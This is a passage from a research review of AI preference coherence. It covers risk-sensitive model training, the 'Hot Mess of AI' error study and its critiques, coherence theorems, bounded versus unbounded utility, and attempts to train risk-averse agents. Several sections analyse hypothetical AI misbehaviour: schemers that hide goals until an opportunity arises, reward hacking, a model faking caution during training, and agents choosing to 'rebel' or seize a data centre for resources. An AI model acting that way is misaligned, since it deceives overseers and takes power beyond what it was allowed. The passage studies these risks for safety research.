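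Suppose one model gives nine responses worth 5 and one worth −10, while another gives ten responses worth 3. The first has the better average, 3.5 against 3. But its worst five responses average 2, against 3 for the second model, so the second model is better at α = 0.5.

Liu and colleagues give the model α as an extra input. A small network uses it to mix several sets of adjustments to the model's parameters, adding about 1% to their number. In their main experiments with Pythia 70M, a very small model, they trained at five settings from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at settings in between. On a task in which the model completes film reviews, the score is the probability that a classifier rates the text as positive:

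| Model | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable, at the matching setting | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Given the setting in words, without training | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The adjustable model roughly matches the better specialist in each column, although the trained models' scores varied by about 0.2 or more between training runs. The setting mattered much less on a task about avoiding harmful responses. A cautious model trained only at α = 0.1 was almost as good as the adjustable one at every level tested, so developers could have used it instead.

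Prompting alone worked poorly, just as instructions to love risk had left most of the Mistral copy's caution in place. The setting works because training connected it to the model's behaviour.

"Risk" here refers to the quality of the model's own responses. The experiments don't test whether changing α would affect a choice between certain money and a gamble. If the setting carried over to gambles, the model would no longer follow expected utility. At α = 0.5, a certain 3 beats a coin flip between 2 and 10, because the coin flip is valued only by its worst half, which is 2. If each option is replaced with an even chance of that option or 100, the first is still worth 3, but the worst half of the second contains both 2 and 10 and averages 6. The preference reverses, which violates independence.

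### An experiment to separate size, distillation and post-training

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version, like comparing the Mistral copies, rules out differences in size and pre-training text as causes. Comparisons between released products don't rule these out. For example, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compares two versions of ChatGPT, and OpenAI could have changed the model's size, data and post-training all at once between them.

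Matched pairs still leave the effect of size open. They also only cover what happened after the developer saved the base version, which may already reflect curated text or distillation from a post-trained teacher. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary them independently:

- **Size.** Train base models of four sizes on the same text.
- **Distillation.** Train a second base model of each size to imitate one teacher, which should itself be a base model so that the students don't inherit its post-training.
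- **Post-training.** Leave one copy of each base model alone. Give others instruction tuning, instruction tuning plus safety training, or fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, with three runs of each.

This makes 80 models. Some of the work could start from existing models, because the four middle K2-Horizon models already share their pre-training text. Training every size on the same examples might not allow a fair comparison if larger models need more data to change. Researchers should therefore save checkpoints and also compare models that have learned the training task equally well.

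A good test of post-training's effects would score every model by the probabilities it assigns to the same answers and record refusals separately. Prices, such as the guaranteed amount of money a model values as much as a gamble, would help to separate a change in ranking from a change in decisiveness. The outcomes in the test should not appear in any of the post-training data.

If size makes preferences more coherent, larger base models should be more consistent than smaller ones. If post-training is responsible, base models of different sizes should be about equally consistent, and each should improve by about the same amount with post-training. If distillation has an effect, distilled models should differ from ordinary models of the same size. Size and post-training could also interact, so that the same instruction tuning improves larger models more. Chat models would then show the trend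 that Mazeika and colleagues found, even if their base versions showed none.

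## Consistency of errors in longer and harder tasks

A model that fails 30 times to fix a software bug might make the same mistake every time or a different one each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measures how the mix of these two kinds of failure changes as tasks get longer and models get larger. Most of its tasks have known right answers, so the study measures how models perform rather than which outcomes they prefer.

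### The hot mess hypothesis

The study takes its title from a blog post by one of its researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He tested the idea by surveying 14 volunteers with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four drew up lists totalling 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. No volunteer did both rankings or knew the hypothesis.

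Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the volunteers agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. The coherence question had several parts, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. An entity can do well on one of these and poorly on the other. For example, a person with many unrelated projects fits no simple utility function but may pursue each project efficiently.

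Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that clever agents may only look incoherent because people don't understand their reasons. Commenters on his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, offered other explanations. An oak seems coherent because a simple description covers everything it does, yet a thirsty oak won't pull a lever to get water. And if organizations become well known by being either clever or well coordinated, a list of well-known ones will contain few that are neither, which makes the two qualities look opposed even if they are unrelated. The survey is therefore evidence about how people use the word "coherent" more than about how agents behave.

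### Separating bias from variance

The 2026 study replaces these opinions with a measurement. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has a bias, and one whose readings scatter around the true weight has variance. The average squared error is the sum of two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers spread around that average. Hägele and colleagues estimated both by running the same trained model many times on each question, whereas statisticians usually train a model many times. The variance comes from randomness in the model's output and, on the exam questions, from changes to the worked examples in the prompt.

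*Error-incoherence* is the total variance of a model's answers over a set of questions, divided by their total error. A value of 0 means the model answers each question the same way every time, so it repeats any mistakes. A value of 1 means its average answers are correct and all its error comes from variation around those averages.

A rise in error-incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more erratic. Suppose one model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 25%. A better model has a bias² of 0.05 and a variance of 0.05. Its error is 0.10 and its variance is half the first model's, but its error-incoherence is 50%.

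### Exams, bug fixes and questions about shutdown

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were among the leading reasoning models in summer 2025, and several sizes of Qwen3 up to 32 billion parameters. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. The tasks included two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA, on which the models made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples. In the main results, the three leading models gave a probability for every option instead of choosing one letter, so they could express doubt without guessing.

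In SWE-bench, models try to fix real problems in software projects, and the researchers recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. They also asked safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected, and scored the answers against the one labelled as aligned. In a version without answer options, they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the replies varied. Because this version has no right answer, they could measure variance but not bias.

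### Longer attempts and more varied errors

On all these tasks, error-incoherence (or variance, for the open-ended questions) generally rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This is the study's most consistent result. For the Qwen3 models on GPQA, the relationship was almost the same at every model size, although the larger models scored better. Length also predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

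The safety results are more mixed than the exam results. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose that example for its unusually high variance. Their more detailed charts of the multiple-choice safety questions also leave out sets with no noticeable trend.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for this. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question (or more actions, on SWE-bench) had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter attempts, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

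*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this control isn't enough, because a long argument may justify more of the options than a short one. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at a question whose right answer is A. Of the 15 short attempts, six give A and nine give B. Of the 15 long ones, six give A and three give each of B, C and D. Accuracy is 40% in both groups, but the errors are more varied in the long one. According to the critique, this difference could be a property of the question and say little about the model. That is a fair objection to the claim that length causes varied errors, but it matters less for prediction, since a user who sees a long chain of reasoning still has reason to expect a less repeatable mistake.

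Causation could also run the other way, with models writing more because they are wavering between answers. A better test of cause is to give models larger reasoning budgets, which improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every leading model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that larger budgets help models notice and correct mistakes. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, but found no clear pattern.

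Averaging several attempts, known as *ensembling*, reduced error-incoherence much more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. For example, if bias² and variance are both 0.05, averaging five attempts cuts variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 50% to 17%. Averaging works for exam answers, but it can't reverse an agent's irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

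*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that three kinds of failure contribute to the measure: an agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh the relevant considerations wrongly. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision and, separately, giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that remain after both changes would be more likely to reflect the model's values. The post predicts that forgetting explains most of the effect of length, but it doesn't report a test of this.

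### What happens as models get larger

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easiest questions and higher on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

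Results on GPQA were similar. The researchers also tested the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and error-incoherence on the hardest questions tended to rise with model size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. He argues that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew.

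The measure itself may produce part of the trend. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) examined the main version, which averages the logarithms of probabilities. When each attempt gives a single answer, that average lands almost entirely on the model's most common answer. Error-incoherence on one question is then roughly

(share of attempts that differ from the most common answer) / (share of attempts that are wrong)

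If the most common answer is correct, the top and bottom of this fraction count the same attempts. The result is about 100%, however rarely the model goes wrong. The researchers also used a version based on the Brier score, which averages the probabilities directly. The table shows both versions for 30 attempts at one question, when all the wrong attempts give the same answer:

| Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Main version | Brier version |
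|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 33% |
| 20 | 10 | 100% | 67% |
| 29 | 1 | 100% | 97% |

Both versions of error-incoherence rise as the model improves, and in this simple case the Brier version equals accuracy. A small model that always gives the same plausible wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, while a larger model that usually gives the right answer has a high one. Some of the rise on hard questions could therefore reflect better models. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both versions, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because both depend on accuracy.

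Easy questions can show the opposite trend for an equally harmless reason. If a larger model stops making occasional slips but still misses the few questions it always missed, all its remaining error is bias. Some of that bias may come from mistakes in the answer key, which the calculation treats as perfect.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it consistently, and that reliability didn't improve uniformly with capability. An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries but only a 17% chance of succeeding every time. Across runs, the agents usually chose similar kinds of action but took them in a different order. These results show how often agents vary, whereas error-incoherence measures how much of their error comes from that variation.

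### A small network that imitates an optimizer

The researchers also trained their own small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer. An optimizer is a procedure that looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The function here was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

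The lowest point is b, and the matrix A sets the steepness in each direction. The training data contained 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps. The researchers wrote each position and step as a string of digits. The networks learned to predict the next step from the current position, much as a language model predicts the next word.

In the test, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, and each step built on the network's own earlier steps. As network size increased, the networks finished closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

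If such a trend continued, nearly all the remaining error would eventually be variance. Suppose bias² starts at 0.30 and variance at 0.10, and each doubling in model size halves bias² and cuts variance by a quarter. After five doublings, total error would fall from 0.40 to 0.033, and variance's share of it would rise from 25% to 72%.

RobertM objects that the small networks' bias comes from a lack of ability. The networks lose the path and get stuck, so they fail consistently without pursuing a wrong goal. The experiment therefore can't show whether a capable system would have a wrong goal.

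The setup also favours variance in the long run. The networks always gave their most probable output, so the variance comes from different starting points rather than repeated attempts at the same one. The optimizer they copied takes steps of a fixed length, so it keeps stepping across the bottom of the bowl instead of settling there. Even a perfect copy would finish slightly off centre, in a direction that depends on where it started, and almost all its error would be variance. The effect may be too small to matter for these networks, but it would limit how far anyone could extrapolate the trend.

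### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI whose goal is to run a nuclear power plant but which gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They expect such failures because small errors tend to accumulate over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them, and because making any complex system act as a consistent optimizer takes a lot of work.

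RobertM pointed out that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are already working hard to build systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this confuses the overall error rate with how much variance contributes to it. He argued that companies are trying hard to reduce errors but do little to influence how those errors divide into bias and variance, and that the study is about what the remaining errors will look like.

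Hägele and colleagues make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they worry that it would become the main source of error, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one. They therefore recommend relatively more research on badly specified goals and on *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it.

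RobertM mainly objects that variance's share of a system's error does not show how dangerous the system is. If variance is 0.001 and bias is 0.000001, error-incoherence is close to 100%, but the system almost always does what it is trying to do. Sohl-Dickstein replied that people would be in a much better position with such a system, because its bad behaviour is less likely to be consistent across copies and over time.

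That reply is reasonable for errors that stay separate, but a consistent error can build up. Suppose each of an agent's actions has a variance of 0.01 and a bias² of 0.0001, so error-incoherence is 99%. If the errors add up over 1,000 actions and the random parts are independent, the total variance is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, but the total bias² is 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100, so error-incoherence for the whole sequence is only 9%. In the study's tasks, by contrast, longer sequences had more varied errors, so the errors evidently didn't add up this way. The pattern could still differ for an agent that pushed slightly in one direction for months.

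RobertM also says that the study rules out deceptive schemers by assumption, meaning models that behave well until they have a chance to pursue a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, which counts as bias. This is true if researchers test the situation in which the schemer acts. But if the chance to act comes up at random in 1% of attempts at a task, and good behaviour scores 0 and bad behaviour 1, then bias² is 0.01² = 0.0001 and variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Error-incoherence is then 99%, even though the bad behaviour is deliberate.

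An older objection is that an agent doesn't need to be coherent to do great harm. One reply to the 2023 post retells its argument from the point of view of amoebas, who reassure themselves that humans are too inconsistent to threaten them. People regularly kill amoebas with soap and bleach, often without noticing. Sohl-Dickstein had already acknowledged part of this in the post, which describes an agent's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

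The dispute changed how the researchers present their work. In the replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of them agreed that "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", although the abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference website still uses "incoherence". The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

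### Steadier preferences and more varied errors

In the ladder experiment in *Incoherent Values?*, turning on reasoning made stated preferences more consistent in five of six models. This does not necessarily contradict Hägele and colleagues' main result, that errors vary more when models reason for longer. The ladder experiment compared the same questions with reasoning on and off, while their result compares long and short reasoning that arose naturally in models already in reasoning mode. Hägele and colleagues also varied reasoning budgets, which is closer to the ladder experiment, and found that more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models.

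The studies also measure different things. The ladder test compares a model's choices across different questions, whereas error-incoherence compares repeated attempts at one question and requires a known right answer. Reasoning can improve a model's results on the ladder test while raising its error-incoherence. Suppose that without reasoning, a model always gives the same wrong answer to a physics problem. With reasoning, it answers correctly 60% of the time and makes various mistakes otherwise. It is more accurate, but its error-incoherence has risen from zero. Reasoning through a ladder question might also help it notice that one outcome is better than another.

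The length of the reasoning may also matter. The ladder experiment limited most models to 3,000 tokens or fewer in reasoning mode, while the exam tests allowed Sonnet 4 up to 32,000 and the OpenAI models up to 100,000. Comparing two outcomes takes few steps, so small differences early in the reasoning have less chance to grow into different answers. Each point on a ladder curve also combines repeated answers, which hides some of the variation between attempts, as ensembling does.

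Researchers could check this explanation by asking models the ladder questions under several reasoning budgets and comparing long and short attempts at the same question within each budget. If the explanation is right, larger budgets should make preferences steadier on average, but the longest attempts within each budget should still disagree with one another the most.

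## Whether the trends point to unbounded maximizers

There is a reasonable case that language models are becoming unbounded maximizers. In the 500-outcome study, more capable chat models contradicted themselves less, valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes, and named their top-ranked option more often in free answers (up to about 60% of the time). An agent that contradicts itself can lose things it could have kept, as in the money pump, so its developers have a reason to remove the contradictions. Companies also train models by rewarding results on long tasks, which favours models that keep working until they get the result. If these trends continue for a few more years, we might expect models that pursue their goals consistently and without giving up.

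For a model to be an unbounded maximizer, the utility function that researchers fit to its answers must also guide what it does and rise without limit. The classic coherence arguments bear mostly on the first condition and hardly at all on the second.

### Pressure towards coherence

Omohundro (2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A system that can improve itself needs a standard for what counts as an improvement, so it will clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function. *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. It has to choose which game to play each time it acts, and a utility function lets it weigh one against the other. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds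 that any irrationality is an opportunity for self-improvement, so systems will work to become more rational.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, listed under LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, belongs to the same tradition. His general idea is that if an agent avoids a particular way of defeating its own purposes, we can describe it as coherent in a corresponding way. For example, an agent that no money pump can exploit doesn't act on circular preferences.

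Omohundro's argument starts with a system that already redesigns itself to increase its expected utility. It may explain how an inconsistent maximizer becomes more consistent, but not how a text predictor becomes a maximizer. Developers, not the models, currently decide how to train the next version, and they mostly fix contradictions that cause them problems. A coding agent that keeps undoing its own changes will fail its tests, and reinforcement learning will discourage that behavior. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to a coffee mug, and the mug to the kayak causes no such problem. Pressure to fix troublesome contradictions is therefore unlikely to explain the coherence trend on a list of such outcomes.

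Omohundro also expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification. If so, a system whose utility function has a ceiling would have a reason to keep the ceiling.

### What follows from coherence

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that, contrary to the usual summary of these arguments, no theorem proves that an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximizer or risk pursuing a *dominated strategy*. Such a strategy never does better than some available alternative and sometimes does worse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, covers only agents that meet its four conditions, so it doesn't show that other agents risk pursuing dominated strategies.

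Thornley asks whether sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy those conditions, and there is good reason to doubt that they will satisfy completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a painting to the same painting with a scratched frame, but has no preference between either of them and a sculpture. It might swap the painting for the sculpture, then swap the sculpture for the painting with the scratched frame, and end up worse off. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up. But no utility function represents its preferences, because the sculpture's utility would have to equal that of both paintings, and the paintings' utilities differ.

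Forced-choice questions make a model pick one option even if it doesn't rank them, so the coherence trend is not evidence that models' preferences are becoming complete. Defenders of the older argument reply that Thornley is attacking a definition and that Yudkowsky's looser claim still holds. That seems right, but the looser claim only supports coherence properties separately, and an agent can have one of them, such as avoiding circular trades, without having a utility function.

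Shah raises a different problem in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. We can't infer anything about how an agent behaves from the fact that it maximizes a utility function, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a program that prints the letter Q all day maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the history in which it does so and 0 to every other history. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, a function like this can be constructed for anything an agent might do.

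*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The program isn't goal-directed in this sense. For example, it does nothing to stop someone who is about to unplug the computer.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is that Shah's argument needs a utility function over complete histories, including everything the agent does. If we fix a list of outcomes in advance, as Mazeika and colleagues did, many patterns of choice no longer fit any utility function, so their result is not trivial in the way Shah describes. But the result only establishes a ranking, and goal-directedness requires the ranking to affect what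 a model does. In the essay competition, models didn't write better for outcomes they ranked highly.

Grace replies to Shah that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour even when they permit it. For instance, a scheduling assistant might prefer short meetings in the morning and long ones in the afternoon, for no reason. It could become coherent by valuing exactly this pattern. But a more natural way to repair the inconsistency is to ask what the meetings are for, which leads towards a goal.

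Shah is right about the logic, and Grace is probably right about the direction of the pressure, but its strength is an empirical question. Even if the pressure towards goals is strong, we still wouldn't know whether the value of achieving them ever levels off.

### What unbounded value commits an agent to

Philosophers have examined unbounded value mostly without AI in mind. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

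If the linear, logarithmic and capped agents cared about years of happy life, they would stop trading at very different points:

| Agent | Utility of n extra years | Stops after | Chance that its ticket works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | Never | Below 1 in 10²¹ after 50,000 trades |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + n) | About 1,000 trades | 37% |
| Capped | 1 − e^(−n/100) | 3 trades | 99.7% |

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it recommends giving up any sure payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff. A *timid* theory implies that there are slight drops in probability that no increase in the payoff can make up for. They show that every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive.

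An expected-utility maximizer is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper limit. The logarithmic agent is therefore reckless, even though it turns down most of these trades. The devil could keep it trading by making the prizes grow faster, for example by squaring the number of years each time. Declining marginal utility prevents recklessness only if it declines fast enough to keep total utility below some ceiling.

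A ceiling has odd consequences too. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and we change it so that 99% of winning draws save ten times as many people and the other 1% save one person fewer. That looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 such changes to the same draws, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory has to reject some chain of improvements like this one. A ceiling on total value would also make helping people here less important if enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies.

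*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends the reckless side, which Wilkinson calls *fanaticism*. In one case, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent one death or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Most people favour the bednets. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites a finding that jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism makes our choices depend on irrelevant facts, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

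According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks people sceptical of fanaticism should favour incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. A coherence test that assumes completeness would also miss this middle position.

Careful philosophers disagree about whether value should have a ceiling, so we shouldn't assume that a model's valuations will become unbounded as it becomes more rational. It also matters what the model values. A model could judge that saving more lives is always morally better, yet place no value on acquiring money or power for itself.

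### Why finite stakes can't reveal a ceiling

The logarithmic curves that often fit models' valuations have no ceiling, but the following function does:

V(N) = (1 − N^(−0.01)) / 0.01

| N | ln N | V(N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 24.1 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 90 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2,303 | Just under 100 |

V never exceeds 100. The two functions are even harder to tell apart than they look in the table, because a researcher who fits a logarithmic curve can choose its slope and intercept. The best-fitting curve stays within about 0.11 of V from 1 to a million. With Thurstonian variances of 1, a difference of 0.11 moves a model's choices from 50% to about 53%. Detecting that shift reliably would take roughly a thousand answers to a single question.

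Extrapolation can fail in the other direction too. A utility function could follow ln N exactly up to ten million and then stop rising, and experiments with smaller numbers would not detect the change. V has a ceiling but doesn't reach half of it until N passes 10³⁰. Whether utility flattens at quantities an AI could actually obtain matters more for safety than whether a ceiling exists.

Gambles don't solve the problem, because logarithmic and bounded agents may choose differently only at absurd stakes. If the choice is between saving a million lives for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of saving N lives and a 90% chance of saving one, N would have to exceed 10⁶⁰ for us to tell ln N from V.

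A model may not take such a question seriously. Zhang and colleagues report in a post about their benchmark that models tend to object that sums like $2.6 × 10⁷⁷ don't make much sense, so the researchers added a note telling models to treat the sums as stand-ins for vast quantities of resources. Answers to such an absurd hypothetical are weak evidence of what a model would do with a real chance to gain power.

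#### The price of a logarithmic agent's cooperation

A logarithmic agent is strongly risk-averse, but how much protection this offers depends on the odds of success. In the next table, an agent with $1,000 has a chance to seize resources worth $10³⁰ and keeps its $1,000 if it fails. Each figure is the certain payment the agent would value as much as the attempt. The last column uses the utility function from Forethought's main example, 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars.

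| Chance of success | Linear agent | Logarithmic agent | Forethought's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10²⁸ | $862 | $1.01 |
| 10% | $10²⁹ | About $500,000 | $10.54 |
| 50% | $5 × 10²⁹ | About $32 quadrillion | $69.31 |

(Forethought's figure of $394 for an even chance is higher because the AI there has only 51% confidence that it will get the money.)

A small offer would be enough to dissuade the logarithmic agent from an attempt with a low chance of success, but nobody could offer enough to dissuade it at even odds. More capable systems will presumably have better chances of success, so a model that valued resources logarithmically would become harder to satisfy as it improved, even if its utility function never changed.

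### Whether a capable agent would keep its ceiling

Forethought describes an agent that would take a few hundred dollars over an even chance of the whole universe, and argues that it would have no obvious reason to change its mind, however smart it was. The agent has *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), which means that its attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it already owns. It satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the usual money pumps don't work on it.

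A CARA agent that declines a gamble also declines a series of independent repetitions of it. For example, a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100 has an average gain of $50, but the agent declines it because the flip is as bad for it as a certain loss of about $36. With 100 independent flips, the average gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall is less than 1 in 2,000. Many risk-averse people would accept that offer, but the agent still declines. Its expected utility depends on the average of e^(−0.01x), where x is the amount won (negative for a loss). For independent gambles these averages multiply, so 100 flips are exactly as bad as a certain loss 100 times as large.

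The same calculation addresses a worry about AI systems that run as many copies. With other kinds of risk aversion, all the copies might prefer that every copy gamble, since their wins and losses would largely cancel out, but copies with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would not.

These results show that a bounded agent can be stable under reflection, but they don't show that a language model would be. Forethought accepts that real AIs can at best approximate such a utility function, because maximizing expected utility exactly is generally too hard to compute. A model that only roughly follows CARA could change its preferences when it thinks about repeated gambles, much as people do.

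### Caution learned on small gambles

If coherence doesn't determine whether utility has a ceiling, training might. Developers can only afford to train AIs on small gambles with real money, so caution would have to carry over to stakes they never used. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it a choice between "Cooperate", a better chance of a modest payoff, and "Rebel", a worse chance of an astronomical one. Cooperation rose from 2% of choices before training to:

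- 70% after supervised fine-tuning on worked answers.
- 70% after *tie training*, which replaced some of those questions with ones in which two or three options were equally good.
- 52% after direct preference optimization.
- 39% with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs.

The results were similar for models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Training on stakes of $100 clearly affected choices at far higher ones. But even the best versions chose to rebel about a third of the time, which the researchers say is far too often for a failsafe.

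It's also unclear how much of a utility function the models learned. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one medium-stakes question in which the model has $70,000 in the bank. The cautious option has an 86% chance of winning $28,000, and the risky one has a 78% chance of winning $890,000. If either gamble fails, the model loses its $70,000. The risky option pays over 47 times as much on average.

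For an agent with Forethought's example utility function, losing $70,000 is so bad that the right answer is always the option with the lower chance of loss. A model could get such questions right by comparing two percentages, without valuing money in any particular way. Some of the benchmark's other questions penalize excessive caution, so this rule wouldn't earn a perfect score.

#### Describing a character

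Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach a broader disposition. They wrote 12 versions of a "constitution", a list of 8 to 13 statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They then used a copy of the model with a constitution in its prompt as the teacher for a copy without one. The training covered open-ended situations from 16 areas, including personal finance and charity, but included no menus with numerical probabilities like those in the benchmark.

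Model family mattered more than size in the training experiments, which used two sizes of Qwen and two of Gemma, from 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the benchmark's questions about money, both Gemma students came close to matching their teachers, while both Qwen students improved much less.

The researchers also changed the format, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words or asking the model to act through a software tool. In these formats, the best Qwen students made the cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on benchmark questions. On Gemma, the directly trained versions did as well as the students or better. The comparison slightly favors character training because it uses the best of 12 students on fewer than 75 questions of each kind.

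When there was no menu to choose from, models trained on benchmark questions often reproduced their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. Their caution seems to have depended on the question format. The larger Gemma student answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact level of risk aversion. It seems to have learned to be cautious in general rather than to a specific degree. All four models also came to favor short-term rewards more, which nobody had intended.

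A cautious temperament might still be enough. Forethought's argument doesn't require AIs to follow an exact utility function, only to prefer a higher chance of modest pay to a lower chance of successful rebellion. However, no experiment has tested AIs with a real opportunity to gain power, so we can't assume that a temperament learned from everyday decisions would persist in that situation.

### What long tasks reward

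Reinforcement learning on long tasks, however, may reinforce a general habit of acquiring resources, because many such tasks require an agent to gather money, computing power or access before it can finish. Forethought calls AIs *ambitious* if they assign high utility to large quantities of resources, and accepts that training may make models more ambitious. An ambitious model that understood its situation could pretend to be cautious during training and behave differently afterwards.

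How much this supports unbounded value depends on what the reward measures. In many tasks, the reward has a ceiling. A coding task, for example, gives no more reward once the program passes all its tests. But an agent trained to maximize profit in a simulated business gets more reward for every extra dollar, at least within the simulation. Developers can get a better idea of what their training encourages by checking how many of their tasks have no ceiling on reward.

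A capped utility function doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, though, because the agent might still seek resources without limit. If success is worth 1 and an agent already has a 99% chance of it, seizing a data centre that raises the chance to 99.9% is worth another 0.009. That gain is tiny, but the agent will still seize the data centre if nothing else matters to it and doing so carries no risk.

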